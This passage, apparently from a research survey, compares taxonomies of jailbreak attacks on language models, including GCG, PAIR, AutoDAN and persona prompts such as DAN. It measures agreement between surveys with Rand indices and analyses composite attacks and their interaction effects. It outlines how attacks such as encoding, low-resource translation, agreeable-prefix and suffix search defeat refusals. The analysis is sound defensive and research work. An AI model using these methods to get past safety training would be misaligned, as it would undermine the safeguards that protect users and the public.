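- Model manipulation changes the model's parameters, internal activity or settings directly.

The first three areas fit best under weakness. Lin and colleagues present them as causes of success, and "generalization glide" covers much of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. The emphasis differs, though, because a developer would usually want to repair a weakness but keep the model's ability to follow instructions or read other languages. Model manipulation fits less well because it describes what the attacker does to the model and requires enough access to do it.

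Lin and colleagues classify automatic methods separately. They treat each method as a search and describe it by the set of prompts it can reach, its goal, and the operation that turns one candidate into the next. GCG and PAIR can share a goal but differ in operation, because GCG replaces pieces of a string and PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the whole prompt. Unlike the seven types of Xu and colleagues, the two separate classifications let a researcher record both how a search found a prompt and which capability the prompt exploits, without deciding which is dominant.

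### Goal

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier taxonomies for sorting attacks by form or generation method and neglecting the attacker's intent. They use 14 categories of cyberattack, including malware, phishing and privilege escalation. Here, privilege escalation has its computer security meaning of gaining system permissions one isn't supposed to have, and is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' type of the same name.

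Hossain and colleagues built a dataset of 114,000 prompts by combining each of 125 plain harmful requests with each of 912 sets of jailbreak techniques. Six language models assigned each plain request to a category, and every prompt made from that request received the majority's category.

This design separates goal from technique. Every set of techniques appears with every request, so each category contains all 912 sets in equal proportion. Knowing that a prompt is in the phishing category therefore doesn't help predict which techniques it uses. Under the MLCommons taxonomy's distinction between hazards and attacks, the 14 categories classify hazards.

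A classification by goal can still help defenders, for instance in deciding which subjects to protect first. Hossain and colleagues tested a small classifier that flags malicious prompts. It tended to pass disguised requests about password cracking and privilege escalation as harmless, but still flagged most of those about malware. They also rank the techniques within each category, which could reveal whether some disguises suit some goals better than others.

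Lin and colleagues also separate harms from attack strategies. They describe five ways to sort risks: by company policy, type of harm, target, field and scenario. One prompt can be classified in all five ways.

### GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN

Three well-known methods show how much an attack's classification depends on the basis a scheme uses and on how the scheme applies it. The table shows where four schemes place these methods. For the last scheme, which allows several labels, it lists the weakness its authors consider the main one.

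| Scheme | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN (genetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Feedback-based | Feedback-based | Heuristic-based |
| Xu and colleagues | Logprob | LLM | Logprob |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Lack of robustness | Competing objectives | Lack of robustness |
| Zhou and colleagues | Prefix dependency | Implicit pattern | Implicit pattern |

Each of the four schemes groups two of these three methods and leaves the third out, but they disagree on which two. Chu and colleagues pair GCG with PAIR, Zhou and colleagues pair PAIR with AutoDAN, and the other two schemes pair GCG with AutoDAN.

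Two surveys can sort attacks on the same basis and still group them differently. Chu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both sort attacks mainly by how they are produced. Chu and colleagues look at how a method arrives at its next change, so they group GCG with PAIR, since both make targeted changes in response to feedback, while AutoDAN recombines existing prompts. Xu and colleagues instead group GCG with AutoDAN, because they look at which signal or tool the attacker relies on. Both of those methods use information from inside the target, while PAIR needs only the target's replies and a second language model.

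The weakness-based schemes also disagree, and one placement is difficult to justify even within its own scheme. Peláez-González and colleagues put PAIR under competing objectives but TAP under lack of robustness. TAP's extra step of discarding unpromising candidates makes the search more efficient, but it's hard to see how it could change which weakness in the target the successful prompts exploit.

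Two unrelated methods also share the name AutoDAN. The table lists the genetic one. Yi and colleagues discuss the other, which comes from a different group and uses gradients to build a readable string piece by piece. Peláez-González and colleagues list both, marked "gen" and "grad". Anyone who matches attacks across surveys by name alone could mistake the two methods for one and record a disagreement that doesn't exist.

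### Persona prompts written by people and by models

Xu and colleagues put the human-written DAN prompt in their "strategy" category, but a similar prompt generated by PAIR would go under "LLM". In Chu and colleagues' scheme, the DAN prompt would be human-based and the PAIR prompt feedback-based.

Sorting by weakness can put human-written personas and persona modulation, in which a language model develops suitable characters, back in the same group. Peláez-González and colleagues place both under competing objectives and separate them only at the next level, where they distinguish handmade from automatic prompts. They don't use the attack's goal at either level.

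A prompt's origin may also be less clear than its label suggests. MasterKey fine-tunes a language model to rewrite human-written jailbreak prompts. Chu and colleagues didn't have access to its code, so they rewrote AIM, a popular persona prompt, using the best template from the MasterKey paper. AIM itself is in their human-based family, while the rewritten version represents the fine-tuning-based family, even though they apparently didn't fine-tune a model to produce it. The comparison between the two families is therefore partly a comparison between two versions of the same prompt.

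### What authors mean by mechanism

The word "mechanism" is used loosely. Strictly, it means the causal route by which an attack defeats a model's refusal. Xu and colleagues mostly use it to mean the procedure or signal that an attacker uses to find a prompt. Zhou and colleagues use a more exact term for this idea when they say that Chu and colleagues' scheme is based on the "attack generation mechanism".

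Yi and colleagues divide templates by complexity and mechanism, so each kind is a way of presenting the request. Their three kinds set the request in a scenario, in a context such as a series of examples, or in computer code.

Peláez-González and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues group attacks by the weakness that makes them possible. This comes closest to the strict sense of "same kind", but a weakness such as attention dilution is a hypothesis about the causal route until someone observes it in a model. Zhou and colleagues assigned labels by comparing descriptions of the methods with the label definitions. The three authors worked independently and then discussed their differences, which makes the labels more consistent but doesn't test whether the weaknesses explain the attacks.

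The paper acknowledges that researchers can't yet measure some of the quantities in its formulas, including a model's ability to correct itself while answering. They also have no accepted way to calculate how much each weakness contributes to an attack's success when the attack exploits several. The formulas define what researchers would have to measure, but for now the classification relies on judgment.

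### Whether sorting by weakness goes deeper

Several authors think weakness is the better basis for classifying attacks. Peláez-González and colleagues believe it gives a deeper understanding than sorting attacks by how someone constructs the prompt, and Lin and colleagues call their classification by capability more fundamental. Zhou and colleagues complain that most surveys explain how attacks work in practice but say little about why they succeed.

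Zhou and colleagues defend their scheme mainly by arguing that it helps developers protect their models. A developer who knows only that a program generated a prompt doesn't know what to repair, but the remedy is obvious if safety training covered too few languages. Each level of the scheme addresses a practical question. The stage at which a weakness arises determines when to intervene, the type of weakness determines what kind of measure to take, and the method of exploitation determines how to detect a particular attack. They also argue that such a scheme lets developers prepare for attacks that nobody has published yet.

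Xu and colleagues sort attacks mainly by how they are produced, but they also note that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different vulnerabilities and therefore need different defences.

The argument is sound as long as the classes separate attacks that need different remedies, but the broadest class hardly does. Of the 43 methods in Zhou and colleagues' table, 34 carry the implicit-pattern label, although it is the main weakness for only 20. Two methods picked at random have a 62% chance of both carrying that label, compared with 4% for the out-of-distribution label, which nine methods carry. Two attacks that share the implicit-pattern label may have very little else in common.

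For example, Zhou and colleagues classify both GCG and PAIR as search-based implicit-pattern attacks, a class they define by resemblance to human behaviour. That definition suits PAIR, which writes in ordinary language and may invent a role or appeal to sympathy, but it suits GCG less well because GCG's strings resemble nothing people would normally write. The proposed defence is safety training on role-play and appeals to authority, and there's no obvious reason this would protect a model against nonsense strings. Zhou and colleagues also list prefix dependency as the main weakness GCG exploits, which is a better description because GCG searches for a string that makes an agreeable first word more likely.

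Drawing the boundaries also requires information that outsiders seldom have. In the scheme of Peláez-González and colleagues, mismatched generalization means that safety training omitted a kind of input, and lack of robustness means that it included too few examples. Telling these apart would require inspecting the training data. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, those data are inaccessible for most commercial models, so attackers and researchers have to infer the gaps from the models' outputs. If a translated request succeeds, they can't tell from that success alone whether the language was absent from safety training or merely rare in it.

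Authors who sort attacks by weakness can also disagree about which weakness an attack exploits. Aligned models tend to refuse at the start of an answer, so an answer that already begins with agreement often continues into harmful content. Peláez-González and colleagues classify attacks that supply this beginning as output mismatched generalization, a gap in safety training. Zhou and colleagues classify them as prefix dependency, which they blame on models generating text one token at a time without going back. The first explanation suggests more training on answers that begin badly, and the second suggests checks while the model is writing. Both explanations may be partly right, and we can't tell from the classification alone which remedy would work.

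Below the top levels, both schemes go back to classifying attacks by how they are produced. Zhou and colleagues divide implicit-pattern attacks into search-based and learning-based ones, and prefix attacks by the attacker's access. Peláez-González and colleagues divide robustness attacks by access, by whether the attacker changes the existing text or adds to it, and by whether the result is readable. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between search-based implicit-pattern attacks and repeated interaction with a model. This is one of their clearest statistical findings, but it follows partly from these definitions, because a method that searches for a prompt usually has to try more than one.

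Peláez-González and colleagues themselves observe that the way someone builds a prompt can also determine which defences are possible. Simple rules may detect prompts that circulate online, and a filter can extract and check the examples in a prompt that relies on them. Chu and colleagues report that even lightweight defences stopped the heuristic-based attacks in their study, and they attribute this to similar patterns that the attacks inherit from their starting prompts. A developer could use that finding without knowing which weakness the attacks exploit.

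Zhou and colleagues tried their scheme on iMIST, an attack published after they had collected their material. iMIST disguises harmful requests as calls to software tools and improves them over several turns. They assigned it three of the four weaknesses they define and found that its repeated interaction matched the pattern in their earlier data. This is a useful check that the definitions apply to new methods, but it is a weak test of prediction because it covers only one attack and labels this broad would fit most new attacks.

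A stronger test would use the proposed defences. If Base64 and Zulu attacks succeed because of the same gap in safety training, fixing that gap should stop both. If training in more languages stopped the Zulu attacks but not the Base64 attacks, they would belong in separate classes. Zhou and colleagues call their list of defences a sketch and leave the study of how well they work to later research.

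## How far two surveys agree about the same attacks

Two surveys can group attacks identically under different family names, or use the same names for different groups. To measure agreement, one can ignore the names and look at pairs of attacks. Two surveys agree about a pair if both put the two attacks in one family or both put them in separate families.

### The Rand index and the correction for chance

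The Rand index is the share of attack pairs on which two schemes agree, meaning that both put the two attacks in the same family or both put them in different families. It is 1 if the groupings are identical and 0 if they differ on every pair. Two schemes with many small families score high even if they group different attacks together, because both separate most pairs.

The adjusted Rand index therefore counts only the pairs that both schemes join, and compares that number with what chance would give:

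(*S* − *E*) ÷ (*M* − *E*)

*S* is the number of pairs that both schemes join. *E* is the average number they would both join if the labels of one scheme were shuffled at random, keeping the size of each family. It equals *A* × *B* ÷ *N*, where *A* is the number of pairs the first scheme joins, *B* is the number the second joins, and *N* is the total number of pairs. *M* is the mean of *A* and *B*. The index is 1 for identical groupings, about 0 for groupings no more alike than chance, and negative for groupings less alike than chance.

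### Eight methods in three surveys

Eight of the 17 methods that Chu and colleagues cover are also among the 34 that Xu and colleagues list in their *SoK*. Yi and colleagues discuss all eight too, so we can also compare a third scheme.

| Method | Chu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Feedback | Logprob | Gradient |
| COLD-Attack | Feedback | Logprob | Logits |
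| LAA | Heuristic | Logprob | Gradient |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | Heuristic | Logprob | Prompt rewriting |
| GPTFuzzer | Heuristic | Template | Prompt rewriting |
| PAIR | Feedback | LLM | LLM-based generation |
| TAP | Feedback | LLM | LLM-based generation |
| DrAttack | Obfuscation | Strategy | Prompt rewriting |

The reference lists of the first two surveys confirm that the eight attacks are the same methods, sometimes under different names. Chu and colleagues use "LAA" for the attack that the *SoK* calls "LLM-Adaptive", and both cite the same paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. Both also cite the genetic algorithm by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues for AutoDAN. Yi and colleagues call that algorithm AutoDAN-HGA and use "AutoDAN" for an unrelated gradient-based method.

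The agreement figures that follow are our own calculations from the published placements. None of the three surveys reports them.

The eight methods form 28 pairs. Chu and colleagues put AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and LAA in one category (three pairs) and GCG, COLD-Attack, PAIR and TAP in another (six pairs), so nine pairs share a category. Xu and colleagues put GCG, COLD-Attack, AutoDAN and LAA in one category (six pairs) and PAIR and TAP in another (one pair), so seven do. Only three pairs share a category in both surveys: GCG with COLD-Attack, AutoDAN with LAA, and PAIR with TAP.

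Both surveys also separate the same 15 pairs, so they agree about 18 of the 28, and the Rand index is 18 ÷ 28 = 0.64. That looks like fair agreement, but most of it consists of pairs that neither survey joins. Chance alone would produce *E* = 9 × 7 ÷ 28 = 2.25 shared pairs, and *M* is 8. The adjusted index is

(3 − 2.25) ÷ (8 − 2.25) = 0.13,

which is not far above chance.

The other two comparisons give similar results. For Yi and colleagues' survey, we used the six second-level categories. That survey shares more methods with each of the other two than the eight common to all three, so the table also gives the index calculated over all the methods each pair shares.

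| Surveys compared | Methods | Pairs joined by the first | Pairs joined by the second | Joined by both | Rand index | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Xu | 8 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Chu and Yi | 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Xu and Yi | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Chu and Yi | 11 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Xu and Yi | 16 | 22 | 23 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

Generation Exploitation, MasterKey and translation into low-resource languages bring the fourth row to 11. The last row adds eight methods to the original ones, including CipherChat, MultiJail (which translates requests) and ArtPrompt (which draws words as pictures made of typed characters). Both surveys group these three together. Xu and colleagues call the group "flaw", after a weakness of the model, and Yi and colleagues call it "prompt rewriting", after what the attacker does to the text. Three of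 the eight pairs that the two surveys share come from this group.

### How much the figures can bear

Eight methods are a very small sample. There are 840 ways to assign Xu and colleagues' family labels to the eight methods without changing the family sizes, and 300 of them (36%) share at least three pairs with the scheme of Chu and colleagues. An index of 0.13 is therefore compatible with no real agreement, but also with a fair amount, since placing a few methods differently would have changed it a great deal.

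The comparison of 16 methods gives stronger evidence. The two surveys share eight pairs, whereas chance would give 4.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. They probably agree more than they would by chance, but much less than one would expect from two descriptions of the same facts.

PAIR and TAP are the only two methods that all three surveys put in the same category. This is unsurprising, because TAP is so similar to PAIR that a stricter author might have counted it as a variant. Without TAP, the agreement index for the remaining seven methods falls to 0.07 between Chu and Xu, and to −0.04 between Yi and each of the other two. So a survey that lists many close variants will tend to look more consistent with other surveys than one that leaves them out.

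A single debatable placement can matter as much. Xu and colleagues class AutoDAN as a logprob attack, presumably because it uses the target's word probabilities to choose among candidate prompts. But it would fit their template type well, since it evolves prompts that people wrote. Their overview marks it as working on both whole prompts and single tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. If they had put it under "template" with GPTFuzzer, their agreement with Chu and colleagues would have risen from 0.13 to 0.26, and with Yi and colleagues from 0.16 to 0.51.

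LAA is a harder case because, although it also starts from a ready-made template, its search changes an added string and leaves the template alone. Moving both LAA and AutoDAN to the template type would bring the index for Chu and Xu to 0.63, because that type would then contain exactly the three methods that Chu and colleagues call heuristic. Chu and colleagues note in their overview that all three need a handwritten prompt to start from. The two surveys seem to draw on much the same facts about these methods but use different ones to assign them to families.

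The result also depends on which level of a taxonomy we compare, and neither level is the correct one for the purpose. Yi and colleagues divide prompt rewriting into ciphers, low-resource languages and genetic algorithms, and they put DrAttack under ciphers and AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer under genetic algorithms. If we use these subdivisions instead of the broader category, their index on the eight methods rises from 0.07 to 0.21 with Chu and colleagues and from 0.16 to 0.29 with Xu and colleagues.

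Confusing the two attacks named AutoDAN would distort the result more than anything described above. It would raise the index for Xu and Yi on eight methods from 0.16 to 0.58, and most of the apparent agreement would come from comparing different attacks.

### The argument from disagreement

Low agreement of this kind suggests an argument against the whole idea of distinct kinds of jailbreak:

1. If jailbreaks worked through distinct mechanisms, independent surveys would converge on the same families.
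2. Independent surveys do not converge.
3. So jailbreaks do not work through distinct mechanisms.

The argument is valid, but both premises are doubtful, especially the first. It still has some appeal, because when several people keep sorting the same objects into different groups, it is understandable to suspect that the objects have no natural groups.

The first premise holds only if surveys sort attacks by mechanism in the strict sense, and these three mostly sort by how the attacks are produced. Similarly, poisons act on the body in very different ways, but we would learn nothing about how they act from the mismatch between a list sorted by source (plant, animal or mineral) and one sorted by how people usually come into contact with them.

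Even authors who wanted to sort attacks strictly by mechanism would usually have to rely on conjectures about why each one works. Two careful authors with different conjectures would group the attacks into different families, even if the true mechanisms were distinct.

The first premise also holds only if every attack has one mechanism. If an attack combines two, one survey can classify it by the first and another by the second, and both can be right. ReNeLLM, for instance, rewrites a harmful request and then places it inside a task such as completing a table. Yi and colleagues describe both steps and classify the attack by the second, although they have a separate category for prompt rewriting.

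Each disagreement between the surveys is some evidence against distinct mechanisms if disagreement is more likely when the mechanisms aren't distinct than when they are. This version of the argument doesn't need the stronger claim that distinct mechanisms would guarantee agreement. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. If authors sort attacks by features stated in a method's description, such as whether it uses gradients or a second language model, they will disagree about equally often in both cases. The ratio is then close to 1, and the disagreement is almost no evidence about mechanisms.

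### Whether the surveys are independent

The second premise is that the surveys do not converge and that they are independent. For three surveys, the calculations support the claim that they do not converge, with the reservations above. Strictly speaking, though, the surveys are not independent.

Xu and colleagues compare their work with 28 earlier surveys, benchmarks and frameworks, including Chu's and Yi's. Yi and colleagues also cite the study by Chu and colleagues. Two of Yi's co-authors, Tianshuo Cong and Xinlei He, had earlier written papers with members of Chu's group.

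Later authors can borrow families from earlier surveys, which may make the surveys more alike. If so, independent agreement is even lower than the figures suggest, which would support the second premise. High agreement, had we found it, would then have been poor evidence for distinct mechanisms, because later authors could have copied an earlier mistake.

But knowing the earlier work can also lead authors to classify attacks differently. Chu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Yi and colleagues all describe their taxonomies as novel. A survey that adopted another survey's families unchanged would have less to offer a journal or conference, so authors have a reason to group attacks differently even where the existing families would have worked. We can't tell how strong this pressure was in any of the three cases, but the surveys aren't independent of one another, and part of their disagreement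 may come from researchers getting credit for novelty.

The surveys also have different purposes, and a family that suits one purpose may be useless for another. Chu and colleagues wanted to compare attacks under equal conditions, so it helped them to know which methods need a handwritten starting prompt. Yi and colleagues wanted to show which defences work against which attacks. Xu and colleagues used their taxonomy to select a varied set of attacks for a benchmark, where a family is useful if one or two of its members can represent the rest.

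### Schemes that sort on the same basis

Two schemes can both be right despite a low index between them if one sorts attacks by how they are produced and the other by the weakness they exploit. Disagreement means more when the schemes sort on the same basis. The three surveys here come fairly close to that, since all of them sort mainly by how attacks are produced, but they look at different parts of that process, so the comparison is imperfect.

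Surveys that classify attacks by how they are produced can still put the same attack in different families, because each author has to decide which feature of the production process counts. Xu and colleagues classified AutoDAN by the signal that guides its search, while Chu and Yi classified it by its genetic algorithm.

At most one of the three surveys' schemes, and perhaps none, classifies attacks by mechanism, whatever the schemes are called. This assumes that each attack has exactly one mechanism and that the mechanisms form a single hierarchy, in which broad groups contain narrower ones. Two correct schemes could then have different numbers of families, as long as the families of one fitted inside those of the other. But the families of any two of these surveys cut across each other somewhere. Chu and colleagues group GCG with PAIR and separate it from AutoDAN, Xu and colleagues do the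 reverse, and Yi and colleagues group AutoDAN with DrAttack, which neither of the others does.

This conclusion is much weaker than the original argument's. It counts against particular schemes but leaves open whether there are distinct mechanisms that a better scheme could be based on. The data also can't show how many mechanisms there are, because if the three surveys grouped the eight methods by other properties, their groupings would be consistent with any number from one to eight.

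A low adjusted Rand index could also come from carelessness in applying definitions rather than disagreement about the attacks. To tell which, several people would have to sort the same methods independently under the same definitions. Both surveys report this kind of check for whether an attack succeeded, but not for which family it belongs to. The three people who labelled responses for Chu and colleagues reached 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the human annotators in the *SoK* reached 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure. On both measures, as on the adjusted Rand index, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If annotators sorting attacks into families under one set of definitions agreed at about 0.85, the low agreement between surveys would have to come from the definitions. If they agreed at 0.3, even a single survey's count of families would depend heavily on who did the sorting.

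The choice of families affects which attacks a benchmark includes. Xu and colleagues say they chose the 13 attacks in theirs by taking one or two representatives from each category. Their logprob type has nine members, more than any other, but only LAA represents it. That is reasonable if the nine work alike. In Yi and colleagues' scheme, however, LAA belongs with GCG but not with COLD-Attack, and the benchmark includes none of the attacks they class as logits-based. In Chu and colleagues' scheme, LAA and GPTFuzzer belong to the same family, and PAIR is the only one of the 13 from the family that contains GCG. Whether the benchmark covers the main kinds of attack therefore depends on which survey's categories a reader uses. A reader could settle this only by finding out whether GCG, COLD-Attack and LAA affect a model in the same way.

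## Attacks that combine several techniques

Many published jailbreaks combine several techniques, so a taxonomy needs a rule for classifying them. That rule affects how many families the taxonomy has and which attacks are grouped together.

Whether an attack counts as composite depends on the list of techniques used to classify it, and more attacks count as composite under a list that divides techniques more finely. *Guarding the Guardrails* treats the DAN prompt as a fictional frame combined with instructions that conflict with the model's safety goals. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) classifies the same prompt under a single technique, which it calls cognitive hacking.

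### Four rules for placing a composite

A scheme can give each combination of techniques its own family, put all combinations in one mixed family, file each combination under its dominant technique, or give it several labels. The table shows how many families result if a scheme starts with *n* basic families.

| Rule | Families | If *n* = 3 | If *n* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family for each combination | 2^*n* − 1 | 7 | 127 |
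| One mixed family | *n* + 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Dominant part only | *n* | 3 | 7 |
| Several labels | *n* | 3 | 7 |

The first row counts every possible combination. In practice, a scheme would need only those for which someone has published an attack.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* adds a mixed class to its three basic ones and lists ten text attacks in it. Three combine competing objectives with lack of robustness, three combine mismatched generalization with lack of robustness, two combine competing objectives with mismatched generalization, and two combine all three. Since every possible combination has at least two entries, the same literature could fill three families if mixed attacks were sorted into the basic classes, four if they shared one mixed class, or seven if each combination had its own class. If each mixed attack were counted under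 every basic class it combines, the ten entries would count 22 times.

Peláez-González and colleagues argue that mixed attacks can be broken down into modules that each use a single strategy. If so, treating mixed attacks as a separate class increases the number of families by one, even though these attacks exploit no additional weakness.

Some of the ten entries also stand for whole papers. One covers the study by Wei and colleagues, who tested several simple attacks. Another covers the paper that introduced LAA. The table marks that entry with all three weaknesses, although the accompanying text describes two attacks that each exploit only lack of robustness and one other weakness.

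Chu and colleagues have no family for mixed attacks. They classify Combination, an attack from Wei and colleagues, as obfuscation-based, along with plain Base64. Combination joins Base64 encoding to instructions about the form of the answer. This classification keeps the families separate, as does the single-label rule of MLCommons, but a reader who sees only the family name won't learn about the added instructions.

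Zhou and colleagues allow an attack to have several labels and give PAIR two, although PAIR is a single procedure that wasn't assembled from earlier attacks. PAIR's language model can write a role-play in one attempt and an appeal to authority in the next. Two labels on such a method could mean that each prompt combines two techniques or that different prompts use different ones, and only labels on individual prompts would show which.

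### Separating technique from intent

Rao and colleagues argue that a taxonomy should record how an attack works separately from what the attacker wants, much as MLCommons separates attacks from hazards. They sort techniques by levels of language:

- Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding.
- Lexical techniques rely on particular words or strings, including the suffixes that GCG finds.
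- Morpho-syntactic techniques exploit sentence structure, for example by leaving a sentence for the model to finish.
- Semantic techniques rely on meaning, as direct instructions and misleading examples do.
- Pragmatic techniques rely on context beyond the literal meaning, as role-play and persuasion do.

A separate list has three intents: leaking information, generating content that violates the system's principles, and degrading its performance. The last reflects a broad definition of jailbreaking. If someone makes a translation program do something other than translate, Rao and colleagues count that as a jailbreak even if the output is harmless.

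Rao and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to drop its instructions, gives it a violent character to play, and ends with an unfinished line for that character. They label it with three techniques (semantic, pragmatic and morpho-syntactic) and two intents, because it seeks objectionable content and stops the application from doing its assigned task. A taxonomy that mixed techniques and intents in one list and allowed only one label per prompt could put it under any of the five.

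Five techniques allow 31 combinations and three intents allow seven, so eight labels can describe 31 × 7 = 217 types of attack. A scheme with a family for each type would need 217 families.

Recording intent separately also helps measure success. Human annotators examined 800 outputs from four models. On OPT, 58% of attacks diverted the model from its task, but only 11% achieved what the attacker wanted. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 34% and 18%.

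Giving an attack several labels still requires judging which of its parts matter. Almost every prompt depends on meaning to some extent, so Rao and colleagues reserve the semantic label for attacks in which meaning has the most important role, even though their scheme was designed to avoid classifying attacks by their dominant feature. When they reclassify the attacks of Wei and colleagues, they list "Combination" only as pragmatic and "Combination-1" only as orthographic, although both names suggest composites. They list poems and style injection under both categories.

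### How many combinations are possible

The lowest level of the MLCommons taxonomy has 17 entries. If each is a technique that an attacker can combine with any other, the number of pairs is

17 × 16 ÷ 2 = 136,

and the number of triples is

17 × 16 × 15 ÷ 6 = 680.

The 17 single techniques, 136 pairs and 680 triples make 833 possible attacks. If the order of steps matters, there are 272 pairs and 4,080 triples. Order can matter because encoding a request and then placing it in a story gives a different prompt from encoding the whole story.

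A small number of techniques could therefore supply hundreds of papers with a new attack each. For comparison, the survey by Zhou and colleagues covers 36 papers. Hossain and colleagues used 912 sets of techniques in a single dataset.

But this arithmetic shows only that recombination could explain the literature's growth, not that it did. Some combinations make no sense, such as encoding a GCG suffix whose effect depends on its exact characters. Others may work no better than one of their parts. The total also depends on the taxonomy. The 22 techniques of Hong and colleagues, for example, would give 231 pairs and 1,540 triples.

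One could find out how much recombination has occurred by going through the published attacks in date order and recording whether each used a technique that no earlier attack had used. If new techniques became rare while new attacks kept appearing, recombination would better explain the new attacks. This test would still require a fixed list of techniques and annotators who agreed on how to apply it.

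### Shared parts in published attacks

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers, using a system of AI agents to plan, write and check the code for each one. The success rates of the rebuilt attacks differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction. On average, 82.5% of the code behind each attack was shared.

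This last figure might suggest that the attacks consist largely of the same parts, but it measures something else. The shared code formats messages, connects to models, stores results and keeps logs, which any attack would need. It has a fixed size of 2,014 lines, so an attack with *n* lines of its own has a reuse share of

2,014 ÷ (2,014 + *n*).

Applying this formula to the reported line counts and averaging the results gives the published 82.5%. DeepInception scores 95% because it needs only 101 lines of its own, and an attack called GTA scores 59% because it needs 1,385. A short attack with an entirely new mechanism would score as high as a short copy of an old one.

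Fang and colleagues use more informative labels. They classify each attack by its search strategy (how it generates and selects prompts) and its carrier (how the prompt packages the request). The table counts the 30 attacks by both.

| Search strategy | Story or role | Obfuscation | Code or other formal structure | Rewording | Several carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no search | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
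| Sampling several prompts | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Selection without the target's feedback | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeated revision using the target's replies | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nine labels are enough to describe all 30 attacks, which occupy 12 of the 20 cells. More than half are in three cells. At this level of detail, most of the newer attacks reuse a familiar search strategy and a familiar carrier. But the labels are coarse. The seven single-prompt obfuscation attacks, for example, disguise their requests in different ways, and a finer list might count some of those disguises as new techniques.

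Fang and colleagues give the label for several carriers to only two attacks, reserving it for methods whose main idea is to select and combine techniques. FlipAttack and ReNeLLM have one carrier label each, although Peláez-González and colleagues put both in their mixed class. The proportion of composite attacks in the literature therefore also depends on the labelling rule.

*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compares the steps of attack methods to find the parts they share. It reviews at least 28 attacks and analyses two groups of four in detail. The first group, which includes AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, uses genetic algorithms. In the second, which includes PAIR and TAP, a language model revises prompts in response to the target's replies. The methods within each group follow the same general procedure but differ in how they carry out particular steps, such as choosing starting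 prompts or discarding weak candidates.

Lu and colleagues drew a graph for each group of methods. An arrow from one method to another means that the second changes a particular step of the first in a way they consider an improvement. They call this causal analysis, but they report no experiments that vary one step at a time. They then built a composite for each group from what they judged the best version of each step.

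These composites are good evidence that the parts are interchangeable, since parts from different papers ran together as one method. But Lu and colleagues had already grouped the methods by their common procedure, and they left encoding attacks out of the comparison. The shared parts are also steps in a search, so two methods could share all of them and still find prompts that defeat refusal in different ways.

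*h4rm3l* (2024) provides a language in which researchers can write attacks as programs composed of transformations. Its benchmark tests six models with unaltered requests, published attacks, handmade examples, and composites that software generated and tuned for each model. Once software can generate composites in bulk, giving each combination its own family is hardly practical. But attacks written in the same language don't necessarily work the same way.

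### What would show that a combination is more than its parts

One argument for counting composites separately is that a combination may have an effect its parts lack. Two techniques that each fail alone may work together, just as a door with two locks opens only if you have both keys. A list of individual techniques would not show this.

The techniques in FlipAttack could depend on each other. The attack disguises a request by changing the order of its characters or words, which may also make it unintelligible to the model. According to Peláez-González and colleagues, FlipAttack adds examples, step-by-step reasoning and role-play to make the model more likely to understand the altered text. The disguise might fail without these aids, which would be unnecessary if the text weren't disguised.

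To test this for two techniques A and B, a researcher would send the same requests to the same model in four conditions: with neither technique, with A, with B, and with both. If *p* is the success rate in each condition, the interaction is

*I* = *p*(A and B) − *p*(A) − *p*(B) + *p*(neither).

Suppose 5% of requests succeed unaltered, 20% with technique A and 10% with technique B. If the two effects add up, the combination should succeed on 25%. If it succeeds on 60%, the interaction is 35 percentage points.

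The conditions must allow the same number of tries, and A must have the same wording alone as it does with B. Small details can matter. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from the papers' text alone, the mean success rate was 66.5%. When they also used the original code as a guide, it was 86.3%, and they attribute the difference mostly to low-level implementation choices. A composite could therefore beat its parts by 20 points only because someone programmed it more carefully.

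Testing 17 techniques singly and in pairs, along with the unaltered requests, would take 154 conditions. With 100 requests per condition and one try per request, that is 15,400 responses per model. If success rates are near 30% and each condition uses a separate sample of requests, the standard error of *I* is still about nine percentage points, so only interactions of roughly 18 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Using the same requests in every condition could make the estimate more precise.

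### What the existing comparisons show

The composites of Lu and colleagues come fairly close to such a test. They tried 96 harmful requests on eight models and compared each composite with two of the four methods that supplied its parts. The genetic composite did better than both on six models. On LLaMa-2 it succeeded on 63.5% of requests, against 13.5% for AutoDAN and 10.4% for GPTFuzzer. If those two methods succeeded independently of each other, an attacker who tried both would succeed on

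1 − (1 − 0.135) × (1 − 0.104) = 22.5%.

The composite is well above this figure, which suggests that some of its parts reinforce each other. But the comparison didn't include two of the methods that supplied parts, and Lu and colleagues didn't remove parts one at a time, so a single part could account for most of the gain.

The other composite, built from PAIR, TAP and similar methods, gives weaker evidence. It did better than both PAIR and TAP on five models, including GPT-4, where it succeeded on 80.2% of requests and they succeeded on about 30%. However, GPT-4 itself wrote the composite's prompts, while the older GPT-3.5 wrote those of PAIR and TAP. All three methods used the same model to write prompts only when the target was GPT-3.5. There the composite succeeded on 14.6% of requests, the same as TAP and less than PAIR's 18.8%. Its advantage on the other models may therefore come mainly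 from using a better model to write the prompts.

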